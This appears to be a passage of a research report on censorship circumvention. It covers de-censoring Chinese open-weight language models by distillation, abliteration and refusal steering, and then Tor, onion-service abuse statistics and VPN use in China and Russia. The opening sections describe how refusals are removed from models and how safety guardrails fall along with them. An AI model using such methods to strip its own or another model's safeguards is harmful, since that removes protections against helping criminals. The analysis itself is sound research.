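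Another approach, known as distillation, is to train a new model on a censored model's answers. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports on an experiment in which the American company CTGT trained a model on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash. One DeepSeek model had answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, but the model distilled from it answered that evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT compared the models on 152 pairs of prompts, each made up of a prompt about China and a similar one that didn't mention it, and found that the censorship had not carried over.

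This appears to contradict the earlier finding that R1 passed on its censorship. The results may differ because DeepSeek built some of the R1 offshoots on Qwen, which had its own censorship. Another possible explanation is that CTGT designed its model for finance, so the training answers may have contained little politics to copy. CTGT tested only one pairing and did not establish why the censorship disappeared. It also sells distilled models, though it says none of them use Chinese models.

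Interpretic cautions that a substantive answer is not necessarily correct, and its test did not establish how many of the new answers were true. If a model learned little about the 1989 protests in training, removing its refusal can't supply the missing facts, and the model may invent some. A dissident who asks an altered Qwen about history should check its answers against a source that the Party did not edit.

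### Can the safety refusals stay?

The best evidence that they can is *Refusal Steering* (2025), which changes a model's behavior while it runs, without retraining it. Refusals of political questions fell from 92.35% to 23.82%, while the model scored 99% for safety on JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Given the remaining refusals, the method appears less thorough than Interpretic's. But Interpretic's reported figures cover only political answers, and its edit may have weakened other refusals.

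Multiverse Computing similarly says that it removed only the political censorship from *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored* and that the model still refuses harmful instructions. The name is confusing because "uncensored" usually refers to a model without safety refusals, so an activist searching for one kind could easily download the other.

Uncensored models may not even give a dissident what she wants. After DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, developers released "abliterated" versions, believing this would remove the state's influence. Colville, Yang and colleagues, in *Guided Intelligence*, report that these versions still gave answers shaped by Party guidance. Their study for the China Media Project, funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, tested models from ten companies, including new models built by others on Chinese ones, and found none completely free of that guidance.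 Mills (2026), in *Qwen Political Bias Persists in Uncensored Models*, similarly reports that removing Qwen's safety training exposes its political bias instead of making it neutral.

Political censorship and safety refusals are therefore at least partly separate. The censorship can be removed without removing the refusals, and much of the political slant can remain after the refusals are gone. Some Chinese models handle the two very differently, and a model can tightly restrict answers about Tiananmen but have weak safeguards on explosives. Colville and colleagues found several Chinese models that were easier to trick into giving dangerous information in English than in Chinese.

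But the experiments mostly covered the easy case. A method needs little judgement to tell a question about Tiananmen from a request for a bomb recipe. *Refusal Steering* chose political questions about China partly because answering them carries little safety risk. Requests to organise a protest, persuade voters or get round a phone's security are harder, because a model may refuse them for political reasons, safety reasons or both. In the test by Liu and colleagues, Chinese models refused both criticism of the government and requests to organise people, even though they could distinguish the two when asked. If a model already recognises such distinctions, a developer may be able to make its refusals follow them. But a 99% score on clearly harmful requests doesn't show that anyone has done this for requests such as a protest plan.

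Keeping the safety refusals also does little to stop a determined criminal, who can remove them from the altered model just as he could from the original. Albergotti argues from CTGT's result that if censorship is easy to remove, other guardrails are too. A good version with only the political censorship removed would instead benefit the activist, who could ask about Tiananmen without downloading a model that will help with fraud. Its publisher would not have to distribute such a model either.

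Open-weight models aren't reliably less censored than closed ones. Claude, a closed model, did best on Russian propaganda, while the open-weight Qwen censored most of Interpretic's questions. But open weights let outsiders find censorship built into a model and try to remove it, whereas users of a closed model have to wait for its developer to do so. A Chinese dissident today probably has to choose between an altered Qwen and an American open-weight model. Until someone tests both on the same questions for accuracy as well as refusals, she would be wise to ask both and distrust any answers that differ.

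## Who uses Tor, and how much of that use is criminal?

Tor hides where its users go, so nobody can directly count the dissidents and criminals who use it. Researchers can still see which country a connection comes from and whether it leads to an onion service or an ordinary website. Most Tor users seem to visit ordinary websites. In a typical country on a typical day, about one user in fifteen connects to an onion service. That minority can do great harm, because onion services host a lot of child sexual abuse material.

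### Does repression drive people to Tor?

*Tor, what is it good for?* (Jardine 2016) tested whether Tor was most popular where governments were most repressive, as a tool for dissidents ought to be. It compared 157 countries using data from 2011 to 2013 and found that Tor use was highest in very liberal and very repressive countries and lowest in between. The paper scored repression from 2 (Canada) to 14 (Uzbekistan) by adding the ratings for political rights and civil liberties from Freedom House, an American organisation.

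Jardine explains the U-shaped relationship between repression and Tor use by need and opportunity. Need is what people gain from anonymity, and it grows as the penalties for reading or saying the wrong thing get worse. Opportunity is how freely people can use Tor, and it shrinks as governments block the network or treat encryption as suspicious. A Canadian has little need but can install Tor at no risk, so she may use it out of principle or to buy drugs. An Uzbek may use it despite the risk because her need is strong. In half-free countries neither need nor opportunity is strong, so Tor use is lower.

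The data fit this explanation but don't prove it. If need rose steadily while opportunity fell, the two could cancel out and leave use flat. If people required both, use might peak in the middle. Jardine got a U-shaped curve by assuming that need and opportunity are both fairly low in half-free countries, but had no direct data on either. People also have to learn that Tor exists and how to use it, a step that *Seeking Anonymity on the Internet* (Chen, Jardine and colleagues, 2022) places between need and use.

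The size of the effect depends on how people connect to Tor. Most use publicly listed relays, which a government can block. Others use bridges, which are entry points that Tor keeps off the public list. Jardine estimates that moving from Canada's score to the bottom of the U lowers bridge use by about 166 users per 100,000 internet users a year, and moving from there to Uzbekistan's score raises it by about 213. Over the same ranges, relay use falls by about 23,745 and then rises by only about 6,094. Bridge use is therefore highest under the harshest governments, but total Tor use is highest in free countries because relay users far outnumber bridge users.

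Jardine calls these effects large, but each yearly figure adds up the daily user counts, so someone who connects every day is counted 365 times. Jardine's example of the bridge effect is a rise in China's score from 8 to 14, which would add about 1.3 million bridge users a year, or about 3,600 a day in a country that had 620 million internet users. A few thousand journalists and organisers could still matter a great deal, but Jardine's data can't show whether the extra users are journalists or organisers. In the simplest models, repression also explains only 5% to 12% of the variation between countries.

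Jardine found that countries with stronger copyright enforcement had fewer Tor relay users, which counts against the common suspicion that film pirates use Tor. Jardine had expected strong enforcement to push pirates towards it, but Tor may be too slow for downloading films.

The user counts are also unreliable. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The anonymous Internet* notes that in August 2013 malware called Sefnit started using Tor and disrupted its statistics. The last months of Jardine's data therefore include infected computers as well as people.

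Partial blocking may inflate the counts too, because the Tor Project estimates users from requests for its list of relays. In 2018 its estimates ranked the United Arab Emirates second in the world, which would have meant that nearly 4% of the population used Tor every day. Mani, Wilson-Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Tor Usage with Privacy-Preserving Measurement*, measured the network directly and did not find the Emirates among the top countries by connections or data. They suggest that Tor software there could fetch the list but not connect properly, so it kept requesting the list. If the same thing happened in other restrictive states between 2011 and 2013, some of the use that Jardine attributes to repression was failed attempts to use Tor.

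### How many users visit onion services?

In a later study, *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network cluster disproportionately* (2020), Jardine, Lindner and Owenson ran about 1% of Tor's entry relays from December 2018 to August 2019. An entry relay's operator can tell a user's country but not their destination. However, the extra steps needed to reach an onion service leave a recognisable pattern in the encrypted traffic. The researchers could therefore separate users who connected to onion services from those who went to the open web, without learning which sites anyone visited. They treated the onion connections as probably illicit and the rest as probably legitimate.

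In the average country on an average day, 6.7% of Tor users connected to onion services. The figure was 7.8% in countries that Freedom House rates free, 6.7% in partly free ones and 4.8% in those rated not free. The gap is modest, and even in free countries about 92% of users did not connect to onion services.

For each country-day (one country on one day), Jardine, Lindner and Owenson calculated the percentage of Tor users who visited onion services. They then averaged the percentages, so Liechtenstein counts as much as the United States. Suppose one country has 100 Tor users, 20 of whom visit onion services, and another has 10,000, of whom 500 do. The percentages, 20% and 5%, average 12.5%, but only about 5% of all the users visit onion services. Their summary blurs this distinction by describing the 6.7% average as a fraction of users globally.

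The share of all users could be higher or lower than the 6.7% average. In *Which Countries Visit the Most Hidden Services Sites?*, Lindner reports unusually high percentages in small, free countries such as New Zealand and Liechtenstein, which pull the average up despite having few Tor users. Among the countries with the most users, the United States, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands have somewhat high percentages, while Iran, Russia and China have low ones. Since countries with many users fall on both sides of the average, the share of all users is probably not very far from it.

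The figure also covers only one day at a time. Someone who buys drugs on an onion market once a month and uses Tor to read the news on other days counts as an ordinary user on most days. The share of people who ever visit such a market must therefore be higher than the share who visit one on a given day.

The Tor Project objected, in a statement to the news site Ars Technica, that not all onion services are illicit and not all of the open web is licit. Years earlier, it had pointed to human rights activists who use onion services to reach Facebook or blog anonymously. Lindner accepts that some onion services are harmless and some of the open web is not, but thinks one would have to be "willfully naïve" to deny that most onion traffic goes to harmful content.

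An activist's blog inflates the 6.7% estimate of criminal use, while a hacker who attacks an ordinary company through Tor is missing from it, so the figure is neither an upper nor a lower limit. The difference between free and repressive countries is harder to dismiss. Activists under repressive governments have the strongest reasons to use onion services for good purposes, so correcting for them would probably widen the gap. Counting crime committed through Tor on the open web could narrow it, but nobody has measured that crime.

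Mani and colleagues provide some evidence of what the other users do. They ran 16 relays and added random noise to their counts so that no one could work out what any individual had done. About 80% of the sites that users opened were among the million most popular on the web. Nearly 10% of visits went to Amazon and about 40% to the Tor Project's own sites, mostly to a service that reports on the state of the network. Neither the researchers nor the Tor Project could explain that 40%, though software seems a likelier cause than people. Visits to popular sites don't prove innocent purposes, since someone on Amazon may be shopping or trying to use a stolen card.

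Jardine's earlier paper suggested that free countries bear more of Tor's harms while repressive ones get more of the benefits, a mismatch Jardine calls the Dark Web dilemma. The later data support this for users but do not show where the victims live. If a man in Germany downloads images of a child abused in another country, the study would place that harm in Germany.

### Do most visits to onion services go to abuse sites?

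The most alarming statistic about Tor comes from *The Tor Dark Net* (Owen and Savage, 2015). Tor's directory of onion services was then spread over about 3,000 relays. Owen and Savage ran 40 relays for six months and recorded the requests for directory entries that reached them. They collected about 80,000 addresses. Near the end of the study, they downloaded the text of the sites still online and sorted them by hand.

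Drug sites were the largest category. Sites for child sexual abuse made up 2% of the total but received more than 80% of the requests. One abuse site received about 168,000 requests a day, compared with about 8,000 for Silk Road, the best-known drug market. Whistleblowing sites received very few requests by comparison.

According to the Tor Project, onion services accounted for only 1.5% of Tor traffic at the time. Even if child abuse sites had received 80% of that, they would have made up 1.2% of all Tor traffic, not 80%, as some people took this finding to mean.

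Working out how many people the requests represent is harder. Tor software remembers a site's directory entry until the user restarts it, so one request may cover several visits. But Smithsonian Magazine's *Pedophiles Seem to Make Up a Huge Chunk of Anonymized Web Traffic* reports that, according to Nick Mathewson of the Tor Project, people who visit many unreliable sites trigger more requests. A small group of persistent users could therefore look like a large one. Owen says in ITPro's *Majority of hidden Tor site requests lead to child abuse images* that "we simply don't know" what share of the requests came from people.

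Police and child-protection groups also run programs that visit abuse sites automatically. Owen and Savage doubt that these explain the result, because such a program would probably request each site only once a day. Even if every national police force ran one daily, that would account for few of the 168,000 requests to the busiest site. Their reasoning seems right if police programs visit that rarely, but it doesn't rule out other automated traffic.

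The Tor Project raised a different objection. Most onion services disappeared before Owen and Savage looked at their contents, so abuse sites may dominate the results partly because they last longer. Owen and Savage waited because checking every site as it appeared would have given too much weight to sites that were online for only a day or two. Still, the 80% applies only to requests for sites that survived long enough for the researchers to classify them, and nobody knows the figure for the rest.

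### What if most lookups come from machines?

Mani and colleagues later found that only about 12 million of roughly 134 million directory lookups a day succeeded. The other 90% or so failed because the site no longer existed or the request was malformed. They suspect the failed lookups came from botnets, which are networks of infected computers under a criminal's control, or from programs working through outdated lists of sites.

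Owen and Savage had seen a similar pattern in their data, where the most requested address belonged to the Sefnit botnet. The address no longer worked but still received about 679,000 requests a day, four times as many as the busiest abuse site. Raw request counts are therefore nearly useless for estimating the number of people.

Owen and Savage calculated the 80% only from working websites that they could classify, so requests for dead addresses did not distort it directly. But the failed lookups show how much software uses onion services, and some of that software may visit working sites too. Abuse sites were clearly in heavy demand in 2015, but the 80% is not a reliable estimate of their share of visitors, let alone of Tor users.

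The 6.7% from the 2020 study is a share of users rather than lookups, so a computer that makes thousands of failed requests counts only once. However, an infected computer may count as a user who visits onion services even if its owner has never heard of Tor. The figure would then overstate the share of people using Tor who visit onion services.

Nobody can repeat Owen and Savage's study today, because Tor retired the old type of onion address in 2021 and directory entries for the new type don't contain the address. The change protects legitimate sites that want to stay private, but researchers now have to find onion services through links and search engines, so they miss those that nobody advertises.

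### How much abuse material is on Tor now?

Nurmi, Paju and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users*, collected text from 176,683 onion addresses between 2018 and 2023. For each year they sampled 10,000 addresses and removed duplicates. They estimated the share of sites with abuse material by reading some of the text, searching for explicit phrases and using a trained classifier. Their estimates for 2023 ranged from 16.2% to 23.8% of sites.

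That is ten times the 2% that Owen and Savage reported. Growth in the problem may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it, because Nurmi and colleagues cite a 2013 study that had already found 17.6%. Owen and Savage put doubtful cases in the same category as legal pornography, which lowered their figure. The studies also used different methods to find sites.

Nurmi and colleagues also examined 110 million search sessions on Ahmia, a search engine for onion services. In 11.1% of them, the user explicitly looked for child sexual abuse material. This is probably better evidence of demand than directory lookups, because a person usually has to type a search. The figure doesn't show how many people were searching, since one person can run hundreds of sessions, and it leaves out people who already know which sites to visit.

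Each of the main percentages is a share of something different:

| Source | Share of what? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jardine, Lindner and Owenson | Tor users who connect to onion services, on an average country-day | 6.7% |
| Mani and colleagues | Tor traffic that goes to onion services | 3.9% |
| Owen and Savage | Classified onion sites that are abuse sites | 2% |
| Owen and Savage | Directory requests for classified sites that go to abuse sites | Over 80% |
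| Nurmi and colleagues | Distinct onion sites that share abuse material | About 20% |
| Nurmi and colleagues | Ahmia search sessions that explicitly seek abuse material | 11.1% |

None of these studies gives the share of Tor users who look at child sexual abuse material. Multiplying the first figure by the fourth gives about 5%, but this is not the share of users who visit abuse sites, because the fourth figure counts requests and some users make far more of them than others.

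### Why can a small share of users do so much harm?

Even a small percentage of Tor's users is a lot of people. In 2018 the Tor Project estimated that the network had about 2.15 million daily users, while Mani and colleagues estimated about 8 million. If 6.7% of them connected to onion services, about 140,000 people would have done so each day by the lower estimate and more than 500,000 by the higher one.

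The harm per person also varies enormously. Someone who reads a blocked newspaper gains something valuable but limited, while someone who runs a child abuse site can supply a huge audience. Nurmi and colleagues report that police who seized such servers have documented terabytes of material and hundreds of thousands of users. Each image records a crime against a child, and people can keep copying it for decades.

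Nurmi and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 1,546 people who had searched for child sexual abuse material on Tor, in which 41.8% said that after viewing it they had tried to contact children directly. The respondents were anonymous volunteers, so the percentage may not hold for everyone who searches, but even a much lower rate would put many children at risk.

Easy access may also create new viewers of abuse material. Nurmi and colleagues showed a questionnaire to people who searched for such material, and 11,470 responded. About half of those who answered the question said they had first seen it by accident, and 65.3% said they had been under 18 at the time. These first encounters may not have happened on Tor, but 21 of the 26 most popular Tor search engines returned abuse material, so a teenager using Tor could easily come across it.

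Some of this harm would occur without Tor. By 2011, researchers had documented the wide distribution of abuse material on ordinary file-sharing networks, and a 2022 study found such material on 12% of the sites it examined on Freenet, another anonymous network. Members of Tor forums also store files with ordinary hosting companies and post only the links and passwords on Tor. Owen and Savage acknowledge that criminals have alternatives but argue that Tor is much easier to use. That seems the right way to think about the harm Tor adds. Without onion services, the most determined offenders would probably move elsewhere, while some of the merely curious would not bother.

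The same reasoning applies to open-weight AI models. Even if 95% of the people who download an unfiltered model use it lawfully, the release could do more harm than good if the other 5% include someone able to cause a disaster. It could also do very little harm if the criminals gain nothing they could not get elsewhere. The percentage of criminal users is therefore not enough to judge a release. Tor's percentages don't carry over to AI anyway, because people who download a language model may have quite different reasons from those who install Tor.

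### Could Tor keep the benefits and drop the harms?

Dissidents can read blocked news without onion services, which account for most of the documented harm. In 2014, a reader of the Tor Project's blog asked why the project didn't scrap onion services, since they attracted few users and a lot of bad publicity.

A Tor developer replied that the team occasionally considered this. The developer wanted to keep onion services because they were still new and had promising uses, such as chat systems with no central point where someone could track users, and activists' blogs that could withstand attacks meant to knock them offline. This argument relied largely on future benefits, which was reasonable in 2014. But the harms were already there, and Nurmi and colleagues found plenty of abuse material nearly a decade later.

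Tor could also have kept onion services while blocking the worst sites. Owen and Savage write that the Tor Project could easily change its software so that relays and users' own programs refused requests for known abuse sites. The project declined, fearing that demands to block other material would follow. That fear is understandable because Tor's users include dissidents, and a government that sees Tor block one category will ask it to block others. Owen and Savage call the decision unfortunate, given the harm these sites do.

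Search engines have been more willing to act. Five of the 26 that Nurmi and colleagues tested tried to block abuse material, and three prominent ones answered searches for it with links to self-help programmes. There is some demand for this help, as 48.1% of those who answered the question in the questionnaire said they wanted to stop using such material. A determined user can switch to a search engine that doesn't block the material, but blocking makes it harder for everyone else to find and doesn't expose dissidents.

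The developer of an open-weight model has a similar choice before release but fewer options afterwards. Tor connections depend on relays, so relay operators could still start blocking abuse sites at any time. But a criminal who has a model on a laptop can run it without anyone's cooperation. The closer equivalent to relay operators may be the people who run the websites where users find and download unfiltered models. They could make the most dangerous models harder to find.

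### How do police catch people on Tor?

Court records show that police still identify people who run or use illegal onion services, even when they use Tor. Owen and Savage explain one method by comparing Tor to the post. Someone who can't see inside the sorting office can still notice that whenever one person posts a letter, another receives one. Similarly, an agency that watches traffic entering and leaving Tor can match its timing and volume without reading it.

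Onion services make tracing easier because investigators can control one end of the connection. They can visit a site, send it a distinctive pattern of traffic and look for that pattern where it leaves the network, which reveals the server's location. A similar method can identify visitors. Police can then search a suspect's home and computer for evidence. In 2015 Owen and Savage knew of no prosecution that relied on such an attack alone. A restrictive state with enough access to internet traffic could use the same methods against dissidents.

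Police can also join the sites they investigate. *Assessing police topological efficiency in a major sting operation* describes how Brazilian federal police monitored the members of an abuse forum on Tor from 2014 to 2016. The Tor Project says that law enforcement agencies use Tor to stay anonymous during investigations and run their own onion services.

These methods work because most crime on onion services involves dealing with other people. An officer can pose as a buyer in a market or a member of a forum. A fraudster who uses a model on his own laptop to write a phone script doesn't have to contact anyone until he calls a victim. Police can trace the call or the money, but they have no forum to join while he is preparing.

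## Who uses VPNs, and what do they read once past the censor?

Far more people use VPNs than Tor, and many install one because a government has blocked an app they like. What they read afterwards varies. When researchers gave Chinese students free access to the open internet, almost none looked at blocked news. But when China suddenly blocked Instagram, some who got round the block went on to read about Tiananmen.

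### How many people use VPNs?

In an April 2026 survey by the polling company Russian Field, over 50% of Russians aged 18 to 45 said they used a VPN. Kolomychenko (2026), in *Kremlin Struggles to Solve a VPN Problem of Its Own Making*, also reports that Russians downloaded VPNs more than 9 million times in March. The true share may be higher, because Russia treats VPN use as an aggravating circumstance in some crimes and cautious respondents might deny it. The download figure is a weaker measure of the number of users, since someone whose VPN stops working may try several others in a week.

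When Russia began systematic online censorship in 2012, few people bothered to get round it. That changed in 2022, when the government invaded Ukraine and began restricting Instagram, Facebook and YouTube. Instagram and YouTube are still among the most popular sites in Russia, which suggests that many Russians use VPNs mainly to keep using the sites they already used.

Estimates for China are lower and much older. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2017) cites studies that put the share of Chinese internet users who evade censorship at 3% to 15%. One likely reason for the gap is that most Chinese users never had a Facebook habit that would lead them to evade the block. China blocked Facebook and Twitter in 2009 and encouraged Chinese companies to build replacements.

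App-store download counts are a poor guide to VPN use in China because most VPN apps are missing from Apple's Chinese store, so the counts miss people who get their VPNs elsewhere. In *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China*, Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) found one VPN app that was still available there in 2020 and withheld its name to protect it and its users. App rankings show whether an app is becoming more popular than others, but not how many people use it.

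### What did students do with free access?

The best evidence on what people read comes from an experiment in Beijing, reported in Chen and Yang's *The Impact of Media Censorship* (*American Economic Review*, 2019). Their 2018 draft describes the design in more detail.

In November 2015, researchers recruited 1,807 students at two universities, one of them among the best in China. They set aside 331 students who already used circumvention tools and randomly divided the rest. They gave 963 students free access to a fast VPN-like service for 18 months and encouraged 650 of them to read foreign news. The other 513 received no access, but 328 of them got the same encouragement so that the researchers could check whether encouragement alone changed students' views.

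The service normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up, but only 55% of the students who received free access without encouragement activated it. By comparison, 86% of students who won a free account on Youku, a Chinese video service, activated it within a week. The students evidently opened their messages and accepted free offers, but many didn't want the VPN.

Active users who received access without encouragement averaged 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, including 17.5 minutes on Google services, 9.1 on YouTube, 7.7 on Facebook and 7.1 on Twitter. About 77% of the men and 62% of the women in the study who used the service visited a pornographic site at least once. But fewer than 5% of the active users without encouragement visited foreign news sites more than twice a week. That is about six of the 313 students who received access alone.

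The encouragement came in two phases of two months each. In the first, students received four newsletters about blocked sites, including the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*, and about how foreign coverage of sensitive events differed from Chinese coverage. The newsletters had no visible effect on reading. In the second phase, the researchers set four quizzes and paid $2.50 for each correct answer, which students could find within minutes on the front page of the *Times*'s Chinese edition. Those who had activated the service soon spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on that site.

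Students who had been encouraged to read the *Times* kept reading after the payments stopped. They turned to the site most when it covered news that Chinese media left out. The American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019) reports that during the fiftieth anniversary of the Cultural Revolution, in May 2016, these students spent about 9 minutes on the *Times*, compared with about 2 minutes for students with access alone. Reading also rose when the Panama Papers exposed the offshore wealth of politicians and their families, and when Donald Trump took a call from Taiwan's president.

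At the end of the study, the researchers offered everyone the service at a discount. About 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew, and 52% either renewed or planned to buy a different tool. Nearly 21% of the students given access without encouragement also intended to keep it. Almost none of them read foreign news, so they apparently thought Google and YouTube alone were worth paying for.

### Why did so few read the news?

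Fear of punishment seems a poor explanation, since $10 over four quizzes got students reading and would hardly have persuaded someone who expected to be punished. The students had also agreed to let the service log their browsing. Many visited pornographic sites anyway, though this is weaker evidence because students may reasonably think the state cares less about pornography than about politics.

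Ignorance only partly explains why the students had not been reading foreign news. Fewer than 1% were unaware that China censors the internet, and the newsletters told them which sites to visit. Chen and Yang think the students stayed away mainly because they underestimated how much they would learn. Once they had read some foreign news, they rated it more highly and trusted it more. Chen and Yang acknowledge that habit could also explain why they kept reading.

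The experiment shows that telling people where to look was not enough. It can't show whether payment would have worked without the newsletters, because they always came before the quizzes.

### Did blocked news change what students believed?

*Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford centre that studies China's economy, reports that the encouraged students were 42.4% more likely to have heard of protests such as Hong Kong's Umbrella Movement. Their trust in the central government was 21.3% lower, and they were 64% more likely to plan on graduate school abroad.

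Students who read blocked news were no more likely to say they had taken part in protests. Reading it did more to make them want to leave China than to make them challenge the government, at least over 18 months. This is discouraging for dissidents who hope that information will lead people to protest.

Uncensored news did not always make students more accurate. When the researchers paid for good predictions, the students encouraged to read foreign news guessed that the Shanghai stock index would end 2017 at about 3,046, some 317 points below the other students' guess. It ended at 3,307, so the other students were closer. The encouraged students also overestimated American growth by more. Foreign newspapers gave them facts that China had hidden, but may also have given them a gloomier picture of China than the economy justified.

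The effects were much larger among students from poorer families and those whose parents were not Party members. Students who had circumvention tools before the experiment came from richer and better-connected families. If that pattern holds outside the two universities, the first people to get VPNs tend to be those whose views VPNs change least.

Knowledge spread slowly to other students. If a student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. Chen and Yang used these results to simulate what would happen if many more students had access. Without encouragement, censorship would still work, because few students would read sensitive news and they would not tell enough others. If every student received both access and encouragement, all of them would become informed.

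These findings describe mostly elite students between 2015 and 2017. About a quarter of those recruited missed the final survey, though the researchers found little sign that the dropouts differed from the rest. The logs recorded that a student was on Twitter or YouTube but not what she saw there, so a student who never opened a news site could still have watched a video about Tiananmen. But students with access alone ended up with much the same political attitudes as students with none, so whatever they saw on social media can't have changed their views much on average.

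### What happened when China blocked Instagram?

On 29 September 2014, three days after large protests began in Hong Kong, China blocked Instagram. Hobbs and Roberts used the block to study the gateway effect from entertainment to politics. They collected public Instagram posts tagged with a location in mainland China. People there could no longer reach the site without a circumvention tool, so anyone still posting must have had one.

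After China blocked Instagram, the number of people posting each day in Hobbs and Roberts's sample fell from 6,368 to 3,376, so about 53% continued. VPN Express rose in one day from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China to the sixth. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that between 8 and 16 million people kept using Instagram. The range is wide because they had to guess what share of users tag their location and how often people post.

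Some of these people then went to other blocked sites. New Twitter accounts from China jumped by more than 600% on the day of the block. The new users mostly followed celebrities, and almost 80% of the first accounts they followed were in entertainment or sport. Only 1% of their first ten tweets mentioned Hong Kong politics, compared with 3% for existing users, but by their second day they were mentioning it about as often as everyone else.

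Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages rose by about 160,000 on the day of the block. That day, readers looked up Hong Kong's protests and the 1989 crackdown. The next day, the pages with the biggest increases included the list of websites that China blocks, former Chinese leaders, the man who stood in front of the tanks in 1989, and Japanese porn actresses. These readers seem to have been exploring an open internet for the first time.

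Some of the increase could have been a reaction to the Hong Kong protests rather than to the Instagram block. But Twitter use in mainland China jumped on the day of the block, not when the protests began, and Hong Kong saw no such jump. The Wikipedia evidence is weaker because the figures include Chinese-speaking readers worldwide.

Hobbs and Roberts explain the effect with a simple model of when someone will evade censorship:

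p·U(W + I − P) + (1 − p)·U(W + I) − C − F > U(W)

Here W is what a person gets from permitted activities, I is what she would gain from banned ones, and U converts both into how well off she is. p is the chance of punishment and P is its severity. C is the ongoing burden of evasion, such as a slow connection, and F is the one-time effort of learning how. She evades censorship if the left side is larger.

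When China blocked Instagram, the value that people got from it moved from W to I. That led many of them to accept F, after which they could visit every other blocked site with little extra effort. They did not need to be angry about censorship or interested in politics. The model also shows why Hobbs and Roberts expect this effect only when the block is sudden, the blocked site is hard to replace, and the risk of punishment is low.

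Hobbs and Roberts looked for lasting effects nearly three years after the Instagram block, when the imprisoned dissident Liu Xiaobo died in July 2017. They checked when the people tweeting about him in Chinese had joined Twitter. About three times as many had joined in the week of the block as in an average week before it. Sign-ups had risen about sixfold that week, so each newcomer was about half as likely as an ordinary new user to discuss Liu, but the block still increased the number of people who did.

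### Did the COVID crisis have the same effect?

In January 2020 people in China had an urgent reason to look for information, although the government had not recently blocked a popular site. Officials had been slow to acknowledge the outbreak in Wuhan, and on 23 January they locked down the city. Chang and colleagues found that the number of people tweeting in Chinese from China rose by about 40% immediately afterwards and remained about 10% higher in the longer term. If the number of users who didn't tweet increased at the same rate, about 320,000 people joined Twitter because of the crisis. Hubei, the province around Wuhan, had one of the largest and longest-lasting increases.

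Chang and colleagues sorted 5,000 popular accounts by type to see what these people wanted. They compared new followers from mainland China with new followers from Hong Kong, where Twitter was not blocked. Mainland followers increased disproportionately for foreign news agencies, activists and independent Chinese journalists, but increased only slightly for Chinese state media and fell slightly for entertainers. By the end of the lockdown, independent journalists and political bloggers had gained 3.63 times as many followers as earlier growth predicted, and activists 2.97 times as many. About nine in ten of the new followers of these sensitive accounts were still following them a year later.

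A crisis makes people everywhere look up politicians, so Chang and colleagues also compared Wikipedia in several languages. The table shows how views of pages about leaders changed during lockdown, relative to the rest of Wikipedia in the same language. A figure of 1 means views of those pages rose no faster than views of other pages.

| Language | Current leaders | Historical leaders |
|---|---|---|
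| Chinese | 1.86 | 1.42 |
| German | 2.36 | 1.21 |
| Italian | 3.29 | 1.17 |
| Russian | 1.73 | 0.90 |
| Persian | 0.91 | 0.82 |

German and Italian readers showed a larger rise in interest in their current leaders than Chinese readers did. Interest in historical leaders rose most among Chinese readers, as one would expect if they were catching up on history that the state had hidden. But it also rose somewhat among German and Italian readers, so censorship can't explain the whole increase. Views of pages that China had once singled out for blocking rose 15% faster than views of the rest of Chinese Wikipedia, a real but modest difference.

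### Do these studies contradict the Beijing experiment?

The findings look inconsistent because students who received free access ignored politics, while people who found their own way past the censor became interested in it. More than half of Chen and Yang's students activated the service without being paid to, but they rarely read the news. Chang and colleagues make the findings seem further apart by writing, incorrectly, that these students chose not to evade the firewall unless they were paid.

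The model from the Instagram study helps reconcile the results. Chen and Yang reduced C and F almost to zero, but most students saw little value in blocked news, so the news added little to I. The Instagram block raised I by taking away something people already loved. The virus raised it by making accurate news a matter of personal safety. The quizzes raised I for a few weeks, and by the time they ended, many students had found the news worth reading anyway.

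If 8 to 16 million people got past the firewall to use Instagram, the 160,000 extra Wikipedia views on the first day come to one view for every 50 to 100 people. That is compatible with an experiment in which about one student in fifty became a regular reader of foreign news. The two figures measure different things, but both suggest that only a small share of people with access look for political content, which can still be a lot of people when millions have access.

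The share was probably higher in 2020. About 54,000 more accounts than expected followed independent journalists and political bloggers, roughly a sixth of the estimated 320,000 newcomers. The comparison is rough because some of those accounts may have belonged to existing users. But people who get past a censor to find news are more likely to read it than people who do so to see their friends' photographs.

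Access can also matter long after people first get it. Freedom House reports that during the protests against zero-COVID rules, many Chinese internet users bypassed the firewall to share information on Twitter and Instagram. Someone who had installed a VPN years earlier to look at photographs already had the tool to do this. An 18-month experiment in a calm period would miss most of this benefit.

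### Can users trust their VPN?

The Beijing experiment also shows how much a VPN operator can learn. The service recorded about 1.5 billion clicks, and the researchers could tell which foreign sites each student visited and for how long. They could not read the students' Google searches or see which pages they opened on Facebook, because those sites encrypt their traffic. But a record that someone spends ten minutes a day on a banned newspaper's site would interest the police even if it didn't name the articles.

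Chen and Yang told the students about the logging, linked the records to participant numbers instead of names, and promised to erase their survey data if officials demanded it. Ordinary VPN users have no such assurance. Their provider may hide who owns it, sell its records or hand them to the state. A file advertised as a free VPN may also be malware that can read everything on the user's device, including traffic that encryption would otherwise protect.

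People are most exposed to these risks just after a government blocks something. On the day Instagram was blocked, millions of people needed a VPN and had little time to check who ran it. In Russia, according to Kolomychenko, privacy-focused foreign services such as Windscribe stopped working reliably, and developers built new VPNs to get past the Russian censor. Many of these developers are Russian emigrants, and users share advice about VPNs through Telegram channels. The newer services may be honest, but users have less information to judge them by than they would with an established company. Russia has also stopped mobile operators from processing Apple ID payments, a popular way to pay for a VPN, which may push some people towards free services that have to make money in other ways.

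Running a model locally avoids this problem, but the user still has to download the model from somewhere, and an impostor can offer a fake AI app as easily as a fake VPN.

### Would people use AI differently?

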